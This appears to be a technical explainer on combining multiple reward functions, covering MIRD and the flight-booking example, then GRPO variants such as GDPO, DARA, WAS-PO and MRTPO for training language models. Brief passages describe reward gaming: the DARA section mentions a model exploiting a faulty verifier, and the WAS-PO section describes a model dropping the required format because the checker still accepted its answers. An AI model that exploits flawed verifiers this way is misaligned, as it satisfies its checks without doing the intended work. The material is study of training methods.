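No distribution can fully satisfy all four criteria. Being informative means treating agreement between the inputs as evidence and discarding candidates that behave differently, but being robust means keeping some of those candidates in case the inputs share an error. Such an error does more damage when a method learns more from agreement.

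### Which flight does Alice want?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate intermediate tradeoffs with an assistant that must book a flight. There are four to choose from: $1 and 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, and $9 and 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of $[-1, -9]$ on cost and hours. In the past she has usually taken cheaper flights, which gives $[-9, -1]$. They don't print the scores, but these are easy to work out:

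| Weights on (cost, hours) | $1, 9h | $2, 5h | $6, 2h | $9, 1h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1, -9]$, from her words | −82 | −47 | −24 | **−18** |
| $[-9, -1]$, from her choices | **−18** | −23 | −56 | −82 |
| $[-1, -1]$, a recombination | −10 | **−7** | −8 | −10 |
| $[-9, -9]$, a recombination | −90 | **−63** | −72 | −90 |
| $[-5, -5]$, the average | −50 | **−35** | −40 | −50 |

The $6 flight is not the best choice under any reward function in the table. It beats the $2 flight only if an hour matters more than 1.33 times as much as a dollar, and it beats the $9 flight only if an hour matters less than 3 times as much. Recombining the weights gives only the ratios 9, 1/9 and 1. An assistant whose candidates were just the two inputs and their recombinations would therefore never consider that Alice might want the $6 flight, although a traveller who values an hour at $2 would choose it. Krasheninnikov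 and colleagues want the assistant to allow that Alice might want any of the four flights, and to check with her before booking.

### Combining the weights directly

They compare their own method with five simpler ones that work on the weights and ignore the environment.

The additive method uses the sum $\tilde\theta^1 + \alpha\tilde\theta^2$, where $\alpha$ sets the relative importance of the second input. The method is common in earlier work, but it gives one reward function rather than a range. With $\alpha = 1$, the assistant books the $2 flight and has no reason to ask.

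The Gaussian method applies the bell-curve calculation from the previous section to each weight, again with a flat prior and noise of standard deviation 1. A bell curve never reaches zero, so every possible reward gets some probability, including all the recombinations and intermediate ratios. But in the flight example, the $2 flight gets about 92% of the probability and the $6 flight about 8%. The $9 flight that Alice asked for gets roughly four in a million, and the $1 flight even less. So a method can meet the formal requirement to include a reward while giving it no practical influence.

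Another approach is to draw a number $b$ between 0 and 1 and use the weighted average $b\tilde\theta^1 + (1-b)\tilde\theta^2$. In the flight example this covers all four flights, because with only two features the averages pass through every ratio between the inputs. With more features, the averages lie on a single line in a much larger space and miss most combinations of ratios. They also miss reward functions that take some weights from one input and the rest from the other. For example, averages of $[0,1,1]$ and $[1,0,1]$ never produce $[0,0,1]$, because their first two weights always add up to 1.

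However, if both inputs lead to the same feature expectations, every weighted average of them does too (Theorem 3 in the paper). A behaviour that did better under the average would have to do better under at least one input, but the shared behaviour is already optimal for both. Averaging therefore satisfies the medium version of informativeness, but not the strong one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show why with an agent that must choose among three states. One input rewards only the first feature and leads to one state, and the other rewards only the second feature and leads to another. Both of these states also contain the third feature. An agent that maximises the average chooses the remaining state, which does well on the first two features together but lacks the third. Averaging the weights loses a feature that optimising either input alone would have produced.

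The remaining two methods start from the recombinations. One takes random weighted averages of all of them, which adds intermediate ratios. This method satisfies the weak version of informativeness for the same reason as before (Theorem 4). The other, called uniform points, gives every recombination the same probability and includes no reward functions between them.

### How MIRD works

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines behaviours rather than weights. It borrows the assumption behind inverse reward design, that a designer's reward leads to good behaviour in the environment where they tested it. The name comes from allowing the two inputs to be good rewards for two different tasks. MIRD draws each candidate as follows:

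1. Draw a mixing share $b$ from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories $D$, which are complete records of what an agent does. Each trajectory $\tau$ comes from an agent that pursues $\tilde\theta^1$ with probability $b$, and otherwise from one that pursues $\tilde\theta^2$:

$$p(\tau \mid b) = b\, p(\tau \mid \tilde\theta^1) + (1-b)\, p(\tau \mid \tilde\theta^2)$$

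3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find the single reward that best explains all of $D$, as if one person had produced it.
4. Record that reward as one candidate, then start again with a new $b$.

In the experiments, both parameters of the Beta distribution are 0.5, so about 41% of the sampled shares fall below 0.1 or above 0.9. Many candidates therefore lead to nearly the same behaviour as one of the two input reward functions.

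The simulated agents are noisily rational, which means they follow the noisy-choice formula at every step, with $k$ replacing $\beta$ and each action's long-run value replacing the reward. This value is computed assuming the agent will keep choosing in the same noisy way. The inference step uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the same kind of agent and finds the weights that would give it the same feature expectations as the demonstrations.

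That matching property is the whole idea behind Theorem 1. If a share $b$ of the trajectories comes from the first input, the feature expectations of $D$ are $b\mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^1} + (1-b)\mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^2}$. The inferred reward reproduces them. Every candidate $\theta$ in the distribution therefore satisfies

$$\mathcal F^{\theta} = \alpha\, \mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^1} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^2} \quad \text{for some } \alpha \in [0,1]$$

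provided that the agent pursuing it is noisily rational with the same $k$. The proof treats the simulated averages as exact, whereas a small set of trajectories would only approximate them.

MIRD satisfies the strong version of informativeness because, when both input reward functions lead to the same amount of a feature, any weighted average of the two amounts equals that amount. It is also balanced if the Beta distribution is symmetric, because neither input then has an advantage.

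Theorem 2 puts a limit on how badly things can go. If $\theta^{\text{true}}$ is the true reward, then

$$\min_{\theta \,\in\, \text{MIRD}} \theta^{\text{true}\top}\mathcal F^\theta = \min\big(\theta^{\text{true}\top}\mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^1},\; \theta^{\text{true}\top}\mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^2}\big)$$

Because the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the true return of any candidate is an average of the true returns of the two inputs, so following a candidate is never worse than following the worse input. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound for following a reward from a combined distribution.

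An average can't be higher than the larger of two numbers either. If Alice's true weights are $[-1,-1]$, the best flight under either input scores −10, so every MIRD candidate also scores −10, and the assistant never books the $2 flight, which scores −7. It would have booked that flight if the inputs had been added together. MIRD's protection against compromises worse than both inputs therefore also rules out compromises better than both.

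By the same argument, MIRD usually excludes the behaviour that recombinations lead to. The variant MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates agents that pursue all the recombinations rather than only the two inputs. It replaces the single share $b$ with one share for each recombination, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution (which extends the Beta distribution to more than two shares). The rest of the procedure is the same. MIRD-IF covers independent mistakes and intermediate ratios, but it satisfies only the weak version of informativeness and loses the guarantee of Theorem 2.

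Krasheninnikov and colleagues summarise the seven methods like this:

| Method | Informative (strong) | Informative (medium) | Informative (weak) | Includes recombinations | Intermediate ratios | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Averages of the inputs | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Roughly |
| Averages of recombinations | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
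| Uniform points | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Tests in a small kitchen

They tested the methods in a grid world called Cooking, where the agent can move, cook or do nothing. It can irreversibly turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or avocado toast. The reward depends on the quantity of each food. For each method, they drew a distribution and let the agent plan with the impact rule, usually with $\lambda = 1$. They repeated this with five random seeds.

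In one test, the first input gave cake a weight of 3, the second gave toast a weight of 3, and both gave pasta a weight of 1. Whether the agent should make dough depends on why the inputs might be wrong. If mistakes affect each weight independently, both 3s could be errors, which would make pasta the best dish, so the agent should keep its flour. But if the behaviour each input leads to is good evidence, the agent can rule out pasta, which an agent pursuing either input would never make, and should make dough. MIRD-IF, the Gaussian method, uniform points and averages of recombinations all led the agent to keep the flour. MIRD and averages of the inputs led it to make dough. The additive method led it straight on to making cake or toast, since a single reward function leaves no other options to protect. The test can't show which group of methods is better, because the right choice depends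 on which assumption holds.

Another test used two inputs that agree. One was hand-written and gave cake a weight of 1. The other came from Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, a method that infers what people want from the current state of the world. The kitchen already contained a cake, which someone had probably made on purpose, so this method gave cake a weight of about 0.1. Since both inputs give cake a positive weight and everything else almost none, the agent should bake another cake. It did so under every method except the Gaussian, where the posterior for the cake weight had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which leaves a probability of about 22% that the weight is negative. The agent did not bake, so that it could still do well under candidates that give cake a negative weight.

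The refusal also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying both inputs by 10 would not change which behaviour is optimal under either, but it would move the mean to 5.5 and leave the standard deviation at 0.71, making a negative cake weight practically impossible. That fixed standard deviation, which was much too small for the conflicting flight preferences, is too large here, where the inputs agree.

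The last test examined how the methods balance two inputs whose rewards differ in size. One input gave toast a weight of 1, and the other gave cake a weight that Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied from 0.01 to 0.7. They also varied $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 5. The agent should make dough and then stop, however small the cake weight is, because the size of a reward doesn't indicate how likely it is to be correct. With the additive method, the agent always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour toast just because its weight was larger, since they work with the behaviour each reward produces, and an agent with a cake weight of 0.01 still bakes a cake if nothing else is rewarded.

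MIRD-IF did somewhat worse than MIRD, although both appear as balanced in the table. Of the four recombinations, two favour toast (including the one with both weights), one favours cake, and one gives both dishes a weight of zero. Recombining the weights therefore favours the input reward function with larger weights.

In some runs with MIRD and MIRD-IF, the agent did nothing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain that if all the trajectories in a set end in toast, the inference step may give a negative weight to dough and cake when zero would have explained the behaviour just as well. If enough candidates penalise dough, making it counts as a loss. With the Beta distribution they used to set each input's share of the trajectories, all ten trajectories in a set of ten come from the toast input about 18% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the share were always one half.

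### What MIRD infers from the flights

Theorem 1 covers how MIRD's candidates behave in the training environment but not what their weights look like. The flight example shows that the weights can be strange. The following calculation is not in the paper.

Suppose MIRD draws $b = 0.5$, so half of the simulated bookings are for the $1 flight and half for the $9 flight. Let $c$ be the inferred weight on a dollar and $h$ the weight on an hour. To reproduce this mix, both extreme flights must score higher than both middle ones. The $1 flight beats the $2 flight only if $c + 9h > 2c + 5h$, which simplifies to $4h > c$. The $9 flight beats the $6 flight only if $9c + h > 6c + 2h$, which simplifies to $3c > h$. If $c$ were zero or negative, $h$ could not be both below $3c$ and above $c/4$, so $c$ must be positive. Since $h$ is greater than $c/4$, it must be positive too.

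Any linear reward that reproduces the even mix therefore gives positive weight to both spending money and spending time on planes. With $k = 1$, both weights are about +2.3. A traveller who alternates between the extremes and never takes one of the bargains in the middle looks like someone who enjoys both. Alice doesn't, but the simulated bookings came from two different goals, and no single linear reward with sensible signs can explain them together.

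This is harmless among the original four flights, as Theorem 2 guarantees. The assistant books either the $1 flight or the $9 flight, and each is the best choice under one of the inputs. Now suppose an airline adds a flight that costs $9 and takes 9 hours. Both inputs score it at −90, lower than every other flight. But the inferred reward scores it at about +41, compared with +23 for the original $1 and $9 flights, so an assistant using that reward would book it. Theorem 2 does not apply, because the inferred reward matches the inputs' behaviour only in the environment where MIRD simulated them.

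Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that in a new environment the distribution needs to contain the true reward, not just one that leads to the same behaviour in training. They suggest MIRD-IF when robustness matters more. In the flight example, MIRD-IF can also simulate an even mix of the $2 flight and the $9 flight. With $k = 1$, the inferred weights are then about −0.18 per dollar and −0.35 per hour, so an hour matters about twice as much as a dollar. The best flight under these weights is the $6 one, which no recombination picked. However, MIRD-IF also draws mixes that consist mostly of the two extreme flights, and these still produce positive weights. A designer who knows that money and time are costs could rule out positive weights in advance, but this would also remove the exact match that Theorems 1 and 2 need.

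Reward learning methods other than MIRD also have difficulty with new environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) studies which rewards can't be distinguished using a given source, even with unlimited data. It proves that many kinds of source put essentially no limit on the learned reward for actions whose effects differ between the training environment and the new one. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, so it does not apply directly to MIRD, whose rewards depend only on the current state and are linear in its features. In the flight example, one extra option was enough to cause the difficulty, without any change in the actions' effects.

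More encouragingly, they also prove that two sources together leave fewer possible rewards than either does alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. For example, the long-run values of actions and the total rewards of whole episodes complement each other in this way. But in a single environment most kinds of source leave similar gaps, so evidence from several environments may help more than another kind of feedback. All of this assumes that the sources follow the models used to interpret them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues start from the case where at least one source doesn't.

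### Limits and later work

Krasheninnikov and colleagues present MIRD for two linear reward functions in a small environment with fully known dynamics. Each candidate requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which they expect would take too much computation with neural networks. They suggest a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its own weights, as a possible replacement. MIRD-IF also scales poorly because the number of recombinations doubles with each feature on which the inputs disagree. Five such features give 32 recombinations and fifty give about $10^{15}$, so a larger version would have to sample them.

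The experiments tested how well the distributions keep options open but not how well they help an agent choose questions, which was half the reason for wanting breadth. The flight example is also about asking questions, but it is an illustration, not an experiment.

MIRD also doesn't help if both inputs make the same mistake. Every candidate then repeats the shared behaviour (Theorem 1), so the agent doesn't protect any alternative and has no reason to ask. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of informativeness. If the inputs reach the same wrong behaviour through different weights, MIRD-IF may still produce candidates that behave differently, because it recombines those weights. But any wrong weight that both inputs share appears in every recombination.

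Direct extensions of MIRD are hard to find. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the MIRD paper for the point that learning from several kinds of feedback requires a rule for resolving conflicts, and compares this to learning from people who disagree. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) keep a range of rewards in a different way. In *MORAL*, they learn a reward from each of several experts and keep a distribution over the importance of each one. They then ask for comparisons to adjust the agent to a particular set of preferences, a kind of questioning that the MIRD experiments left out. Since they weight and add the learned rewards, their method is closer to averaging the inputs than to MIRD.

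*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a policy to spread its actions according to the uncertainty about the reward. In a simple test with several conflicting reward functions, ordinary training settled on the reward functions with the highest weight. Adding a strong incentive to act randomly covered more of them, but also produced many actions that were bad under every reward function. The paper's method, ROSA, is designed to avoid both problems. A model trained with ROSA on mathematics problems, using noisy judges, also did better on an unseen competition set when it had several attempts at each problem. This is useful when a system can try several answers and keep the best, but an assistant booking one flight for Alice still needs to find out which one she wants.

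## Adding rewards together: scale, weights and normalization

Designers who train language models rarely compute a distribution over reward functions. They usually score each output with every source and add the scores, using a weight $w_k$ for each of the $K$ rewards:

$$r_{\text{sum}} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

Designers choose weights to express how much each goal matters, but two rewards with equal weights can have very different effects on training. A reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary, how often they differ between outputs for the same prompt, and how strongly they correlate with the other rewards.

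### Why the stated weights are not the effective ones

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt affect training. A judge that can score from 0 to 100 but in practice always gives between 70 and 70.5 has less influence than a verifier that gives half the outputs a 1 and the rest a 0.

Suppose a designer adds a correctness reward with a standard deviation of 2 and a format reward with a standard deviation of 0.5, both with a weight of 1. If the two are uncorrelated, the correlation between the sum and reward $k$ is

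$$\frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$. This gives 0.97 for correctness and 0.24 for format, so training mostly ignores the format. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes this problem in a medical system that combined yes-or-no checks with the unbounded scores of a reward model. The rewards with larger numerical ranges dominated the sum, and smaller but critical ones had little effect.

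The designer could give format a weight of 4 to make up for the difference, but the spread changes during training. A pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.22 when 5% of outputs pass, 0.5 when half pass and 0.1 when 99% pass, so its influence rises and falls while its weight stays the same. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, trained an image classifier on several rewards and found that the rewards differed in range, how fast they were learned and where they leveled off. The researchers worry that a format reward that peaks early will dominate the total. Under GRPO, this can only happen while the format scores still vary.

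GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the sum. This leaves the balance between rewards within a group unchanged, but it alters the balance between groups. Suppose a system plans routes for a car, and a crash carries a 10-point penalty. In one group half the routes crash, and in another the routes differ only in comfort, by 0.01 points. After the division, both groups produce advantages of about the same size. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan vehicle trajectories, warns that the division can therefore distort training when reward scale encodes priorities.

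### Normalizing the sum or normalizing each reward

With several rewards, designers usually put $r_{\text{sum}}$ into the GRPO formula in place of a single reward, so GRPO normalizes the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Their method, developed at the chip company NVIDIA, normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{k} w_k A_{i,k}$$

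The last step normalizes $S$ over the whole batch of prompts by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

The smallest possible case has two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards. Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ rather than $G$, so a pair of unequal scores becomes −0.71 and +0.71. The table leaves out the last step of GDPO, which rescales the whole batch by the same amount:

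| Rewards of output 1 | Rewards of output 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When GRPO compares two outputs, the better one gets the same advantage whether it scores higher on both rewards or scores higher on one and ties on the other. GDPO gives it twice the advantage in the first case. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation of two scores preserves only which one is higher. GDPO does this division for each reward separately, so with equal weights, each reward adds 0.71 to the advantage of the output that scores higher on it, whether the margin is 1 point or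 0.001.

In the last row, the rewards conflict and neither method gives a signal. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO does better with three outputs if one reward gives 1, 1, 0 and the other gives 0, 0, 1. The two rewards' normalized scores are nonzero but opposite, so they cancel when the weights are equal.

GDPO does separate some tied outputs in larger groups. Suppose only the first of four outputs is correct, and only the second and third have the right format. The total rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three outputs the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct output and 0.37 to each of the two well-formatted ones, because passing a check counts for more when fewer outputs in the group pass it.

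Other researchers have proposed the same normalization. *MO-GRPO* (2025) did so several months before GDPO and proved that, if the rewards are uncorrelated, the combined advantage has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with each of them. In the earlier example, the correlations change from 0.97 and 0.24 to 0.71 each. Zhu and colleagues used the normalization for image classification. Hu, Jin and colleagues (*LightningRL*, 2026) used it to train language models that write several tokens at once, with one reward for accuracy and one for speed. In their tests, it left fewer pairs of outputs with nearly equal advantages. *AesCode* (2026) applies GDPO to seven rewards for code that produces visual designs, and averages only the rewards that apply to a given output.

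### What the comparisons found

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model has to choose a software tool and fill in its inputs. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, for 100 steps with four outputs per prompt, and averaged five runs:

| Training | Accuracy (1.5B) | Correct format (1.5B) | Accuracy (3B) | Correct format (3B) |
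|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the smaller model then never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The scales of the rewards may also have played a part. When four outputs are equally correct and only one has the right format, the division enlarges that difference so that it counts as much as a difference in correctness would. Without the division, such groups have little effect compared with groups in which correctness differs by several points.

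For the same reason, we can't tell from the tool-calling results how much of GDPO's gain came from preserving distinctions and how much from giving format more influence. The mathematics experiment has less of this problem because both rewards were 0 or 1. One rewarded a correct answer and the other a response of at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B (a small reasoning model) scored 29.8% before this training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO.

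GDPO shortened the small model's responses on AIME with almost no loss of accuracy. The share over 4,000 tokens fell from 91.5% to 6.5%. With GRPO, accuracy fell by nearly 7 points and 10.8% of responses were still too long. Two larger models lost accuracy on AIME under both methods, though less under GDPO. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO and to 54.6% with GRPO. Results were better on easier problems. On AMC, another competition set, the small model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with GDPO. GRPO was slightly more accurate in a few comparisons, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO consistently outperforms it.

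Later experiments support the tool-calling result more strongly than the mathematics result. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that GDPO raised correct formatting from 81.0% to 97.1% on a newer version of the tool-calling benchmark, and accuracy from 48.5% to 50.4%. In mathematics, however, GRPO was about a point more accurate than GDPO on all three models tested after 50 steps, and both methods left the models less accurate than before training. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses. Training did improve the smallest model on the combined goal of the two rewards. Its share of responses that were both correct and short enough rose from 27.8% to 44.7% with GRPO and to 43.5% with GDPO.

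*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on held-out tool-calling prompts. With three rewards, GDPO scored 0.446 and GRPO scored 0.397. With two or four rewards, their scores were close.

The run logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) describe four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline that gave secondary rewards only for correct answers. The diagnosis was that normalizing five rewards separately had diluted the correctness signal. This is plausible, since the $1/\sqrt{K}$ formula gives a correlation of only 0.45 between the sum of five uncorrelated normalized rewards and each of them. But one run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against the method itself.

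### Tiny differences at full strength

When GDPO divides by the standard deviation within a group, it enlarges small differences as well as large ones. Olaleye and colleagues noticed this with a length reward that varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76. Suppose four outputs have these scores, and both rewards have a weight of 1:

| Output | Accuracy | Length reward | Raw total | GDPO advantage |
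|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.70 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.71 | +0.48 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.22 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.23 | +0.30 |

Training will make the half-correct output 4 more likely and the fully correct output 1 less likely, because of a 0.03 difference in length reward. The raw total ranks them correctly. A smaller weight on length would fix the problem in this group but also weaken the length reward in groups where the differences are large.

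One alternative is to measure each reward's mean and standard deviation once, at the start, and use those values throughout training. *Quark Medical Alignment* does this, mainly because statistics taken during early training fluctuate as the model changes. With fixed statistics, a length difference that is small compared with the original spread stays small after normalization. However, these statistics describe the starting model and may fit the trained one badly.

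Olaleye and colleagues instead normalize over the whole batch. This also keeps small differences small, but it compares outputs across different prompts, so outputs for easy prompts tend to get positive advantages even when they are no better than the others in their group.

### Rewards that rarely vary

Zheng and colleagues call a group active for a reward when its outputs get different scores, because only then does the reward affect training. They measure a reward's total signal in a batch by adding up its squared advantages, which they call its energy. With the sample standard deviation, the squares in any active group of $G$ outputs add up to $G-1$. In a group of four with one pass, for example, the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. With two passes they are 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. The squares sum to 3 in both cases. For a batch of $B$ groups, the energy of reward $k$ is therefore

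$$E_k = B\,\pi_k\,(G-1)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of groups that are active. If each output passes independently with probability $p$, a group is active with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With four outputs, a reward that half of them pass is active in 87.5% of groups. A reward that 99% pass is active in only 3.9%, and so is one that only 1% pass. GDPO gives all three rewards the same strength within an active group, but across the batch the first has 22 times the energy of the others.

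Their method, Density-Aware Reward Aggregation (DARA), multiplies each reward's advantages by

$$\min\left(w_{\max},\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_k}}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the largest active share among the rewards. The square root appears because doubling an advantage quadruples its square. In the example the rarely active rewards get a weight of 4.7, just under the cap of 5 that Zheng and colleagues used. One version of DARA applies this weight to all advantages. The other applies it only to positive ones, so that a correct but overlong answer does not receive a larger penalty for its length.

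DARA mainly made learning faster. In tool calling, the typical run reached a format reward of 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B took 59 or 66 steps with DARA, depending on the version, to keep 99% of its responses within the length limit, compared with 111 with GDPO. Final tool-calling accuracy was about the same as with GDPO. In mathematics, the version that amplified both signs produced the fewest overlong responses on all three models but was less accurate than GRPO on each.

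A fixed length weight of 5 reduced accuracy even more than DARA's changing weight did, so the correction does more than favour length. But the correction depends only on how often scores differ. Scores may rarely differ because the model has almost mastered a goal or has only just begun to learn it. Another possible reason is that a faulty verifier wrongly passes 1% of outputs. DARA would then multiply the advantage of exploiting that fault by 4.7, just as it would for a rare success.

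### Rewards that overlap

If a designer adds two judges that nearly always agree, their shared opinion enters the sum twice. For normalized rewards, Olaleye and colleagues write the covariance between the sum and reward $k$ as

$$\text{Cov}(S, A_k) = w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\, \rho_{jk}$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between rewards $j$ and $k$. Take three rewards with a weight of 1, where two have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is uncorrelated with both. The covariances are 1.9, 1.9 and 1, so the sum follows the similar pair almost twice as closely as the third reward.

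Their method, WAS-PO, first replaces the normalized rewards with uncorrelated signals, a step that statisticians call whitening. It then applies the weights:

$$S_i = w^\top C^{-1/2} A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the vector of normalized rewards for output $i$, and $C$ is the matrix of correlations. This method removes the correlations while keeping each new signal as close as possible to its original reward. In the example, the covariances become 1.38, 1.38 and 1, so whitening reduces the double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

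Whitening can also turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards weighted $a > b > 0$, the effective weight of the second becomes negative when

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

When two rewards are whitened and then added with weights of 1 and 0.3, the second reward's effective weight becomes negative if their correlation exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01. An output one standard deviation above average on both rewards then scores 0.93, while an output one above on the first and one below on the second scores 4.95. Whitening amplifies the rare differences between the two rewards, and the unequal weights make the total favor outputs that score higher on the more heavily weighted reward. If the weights are equal, neither effective weight becomes negative.

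Olaleye and colleagues saw this reversal in a mathematics experiment. They weighted accuracy at 1 and format at 0.3, and counted format only when the answer was correct, so the two rewards were nearly identical at first. Over 500 steps of WAS-PO, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The answer checker also accepted unformatted answers, so the model could drop the format without losing accuracy reward. WAS-PO estimated the correlation from a slow moving average, which kept the weight negative after the actual correlation had fallen.

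On tool calling with three rewards, WAS-PO's weighted training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's on average and higher in all seven runs, but its accuracy on new prompts was lower, at 0.438 compared with 0.446. With four rewards, its training reward was 3.9% higher and its accuracy about 0.03 lower. With two rewards, even its training reward was lower. WAS-PO also normalizes over the batch rather than within each group, and Olaleye and colleagues tested this separately from the method's other change only for two rewards. They don't recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy on new prompts, and they suggest merging rewards that are nearly the same.

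They also acknowledge that overlap needs no correction if the designer wants the weights to apply to the unadjusted rewards. Correlation alone can't determine how much a judge's score should count. Two judges may agree because both recognise good answers or because both prefer long ones, and whitening treats these cases alike. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes another adjustment for correlation. When this adjustment is added to the last step of GDPO, it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it changes the size of the update but not the balance between the rewards.

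### Assigning each reward to the right tokens

All the methods so far give each output a single advantage and apply it to every token. Suppose a model writes a database query that is well formatted and runs, but uses "at least 30" where the question asked for "more than 30". The rewards for formatting and running are positive, and the reward for correctness is negative. If their sum is positive, training makes the whole query more likely, including the mistake.

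Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, try to find the tokens that each reward depends on. Their method, MRTPO, uses the information that each verifier checks, such as the required format, an error message or a reference query. It works as follows:

1. The model writes an output from the ordinary prompt, and the verifiers score it.
2. The model rereads its output with all the verifiers' information added to the prompt, and the method records how probable each possible next token is at every position.
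3. For each reward, the model rereads the output with only that verifier's information removed.
4. The relevance $q_{k,t}$ of token $t$ to reward $k$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities at that position.

If removing the reference query changes the model's prediction mostly at "at least", then that is where most of the penalty should go. The advantage of reward $k$ at token $t$ becomes

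$$A_{k,t} = A_k\left[(1-c) + c\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}\right]$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the average relevance over the output and $c$ is the share of the advantage that depends on relevance. In the main experiments $c$ is 0.5, so a token with five times the average relevance gets three times the usual advantage, and an irrelevant token gets half. The average over the output stays the same.

Zhai and colleagues tested MRTPO on database queries, instruction following and tool calling, with two models for each task. For database queries, MRTPO raised average accuracy from GDPO's 67.3% to 68.6% on the smaller model, and from 71.6% to 73.2% on the larger one. In the instruction-following task, each prompt had between 5 and 13 constraints, each with its own reward. Gains were larger on a test whose constraints the models had not seen in training (2.4 and 3.2 points). In tool calling, the final accuracy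 was close to GDPO's, but the smaller model learned the format much sooner, using it correctly in 97% of cases after 10 steps, compared with 2% for GDPO.

A control experiment supports the explanation. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the token weights within each output, accuracy on database queries fell to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO. Using the same token weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%, so about half a point came from treating the rewards separately. Training steps took 10% to 20% longer than with GDPO.

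The method needs verifier information that can be put into text, and it can't assign a length reward to particular tokens. Zhai and colleagues have not tested it with rewards from judges. They also warn that more efficient training makes misspecified rewards easier to optimise.

### Equal influence and unequal reliability

Normalization gives rewards similar influence, whether or not their scores are accurate. Suppose a judge gives nearly random scores that differ by only 0.01. These differences have little effect on a raw sum, but GDPO enlarges them until the judge's scores count as much as a reliable verifier's.

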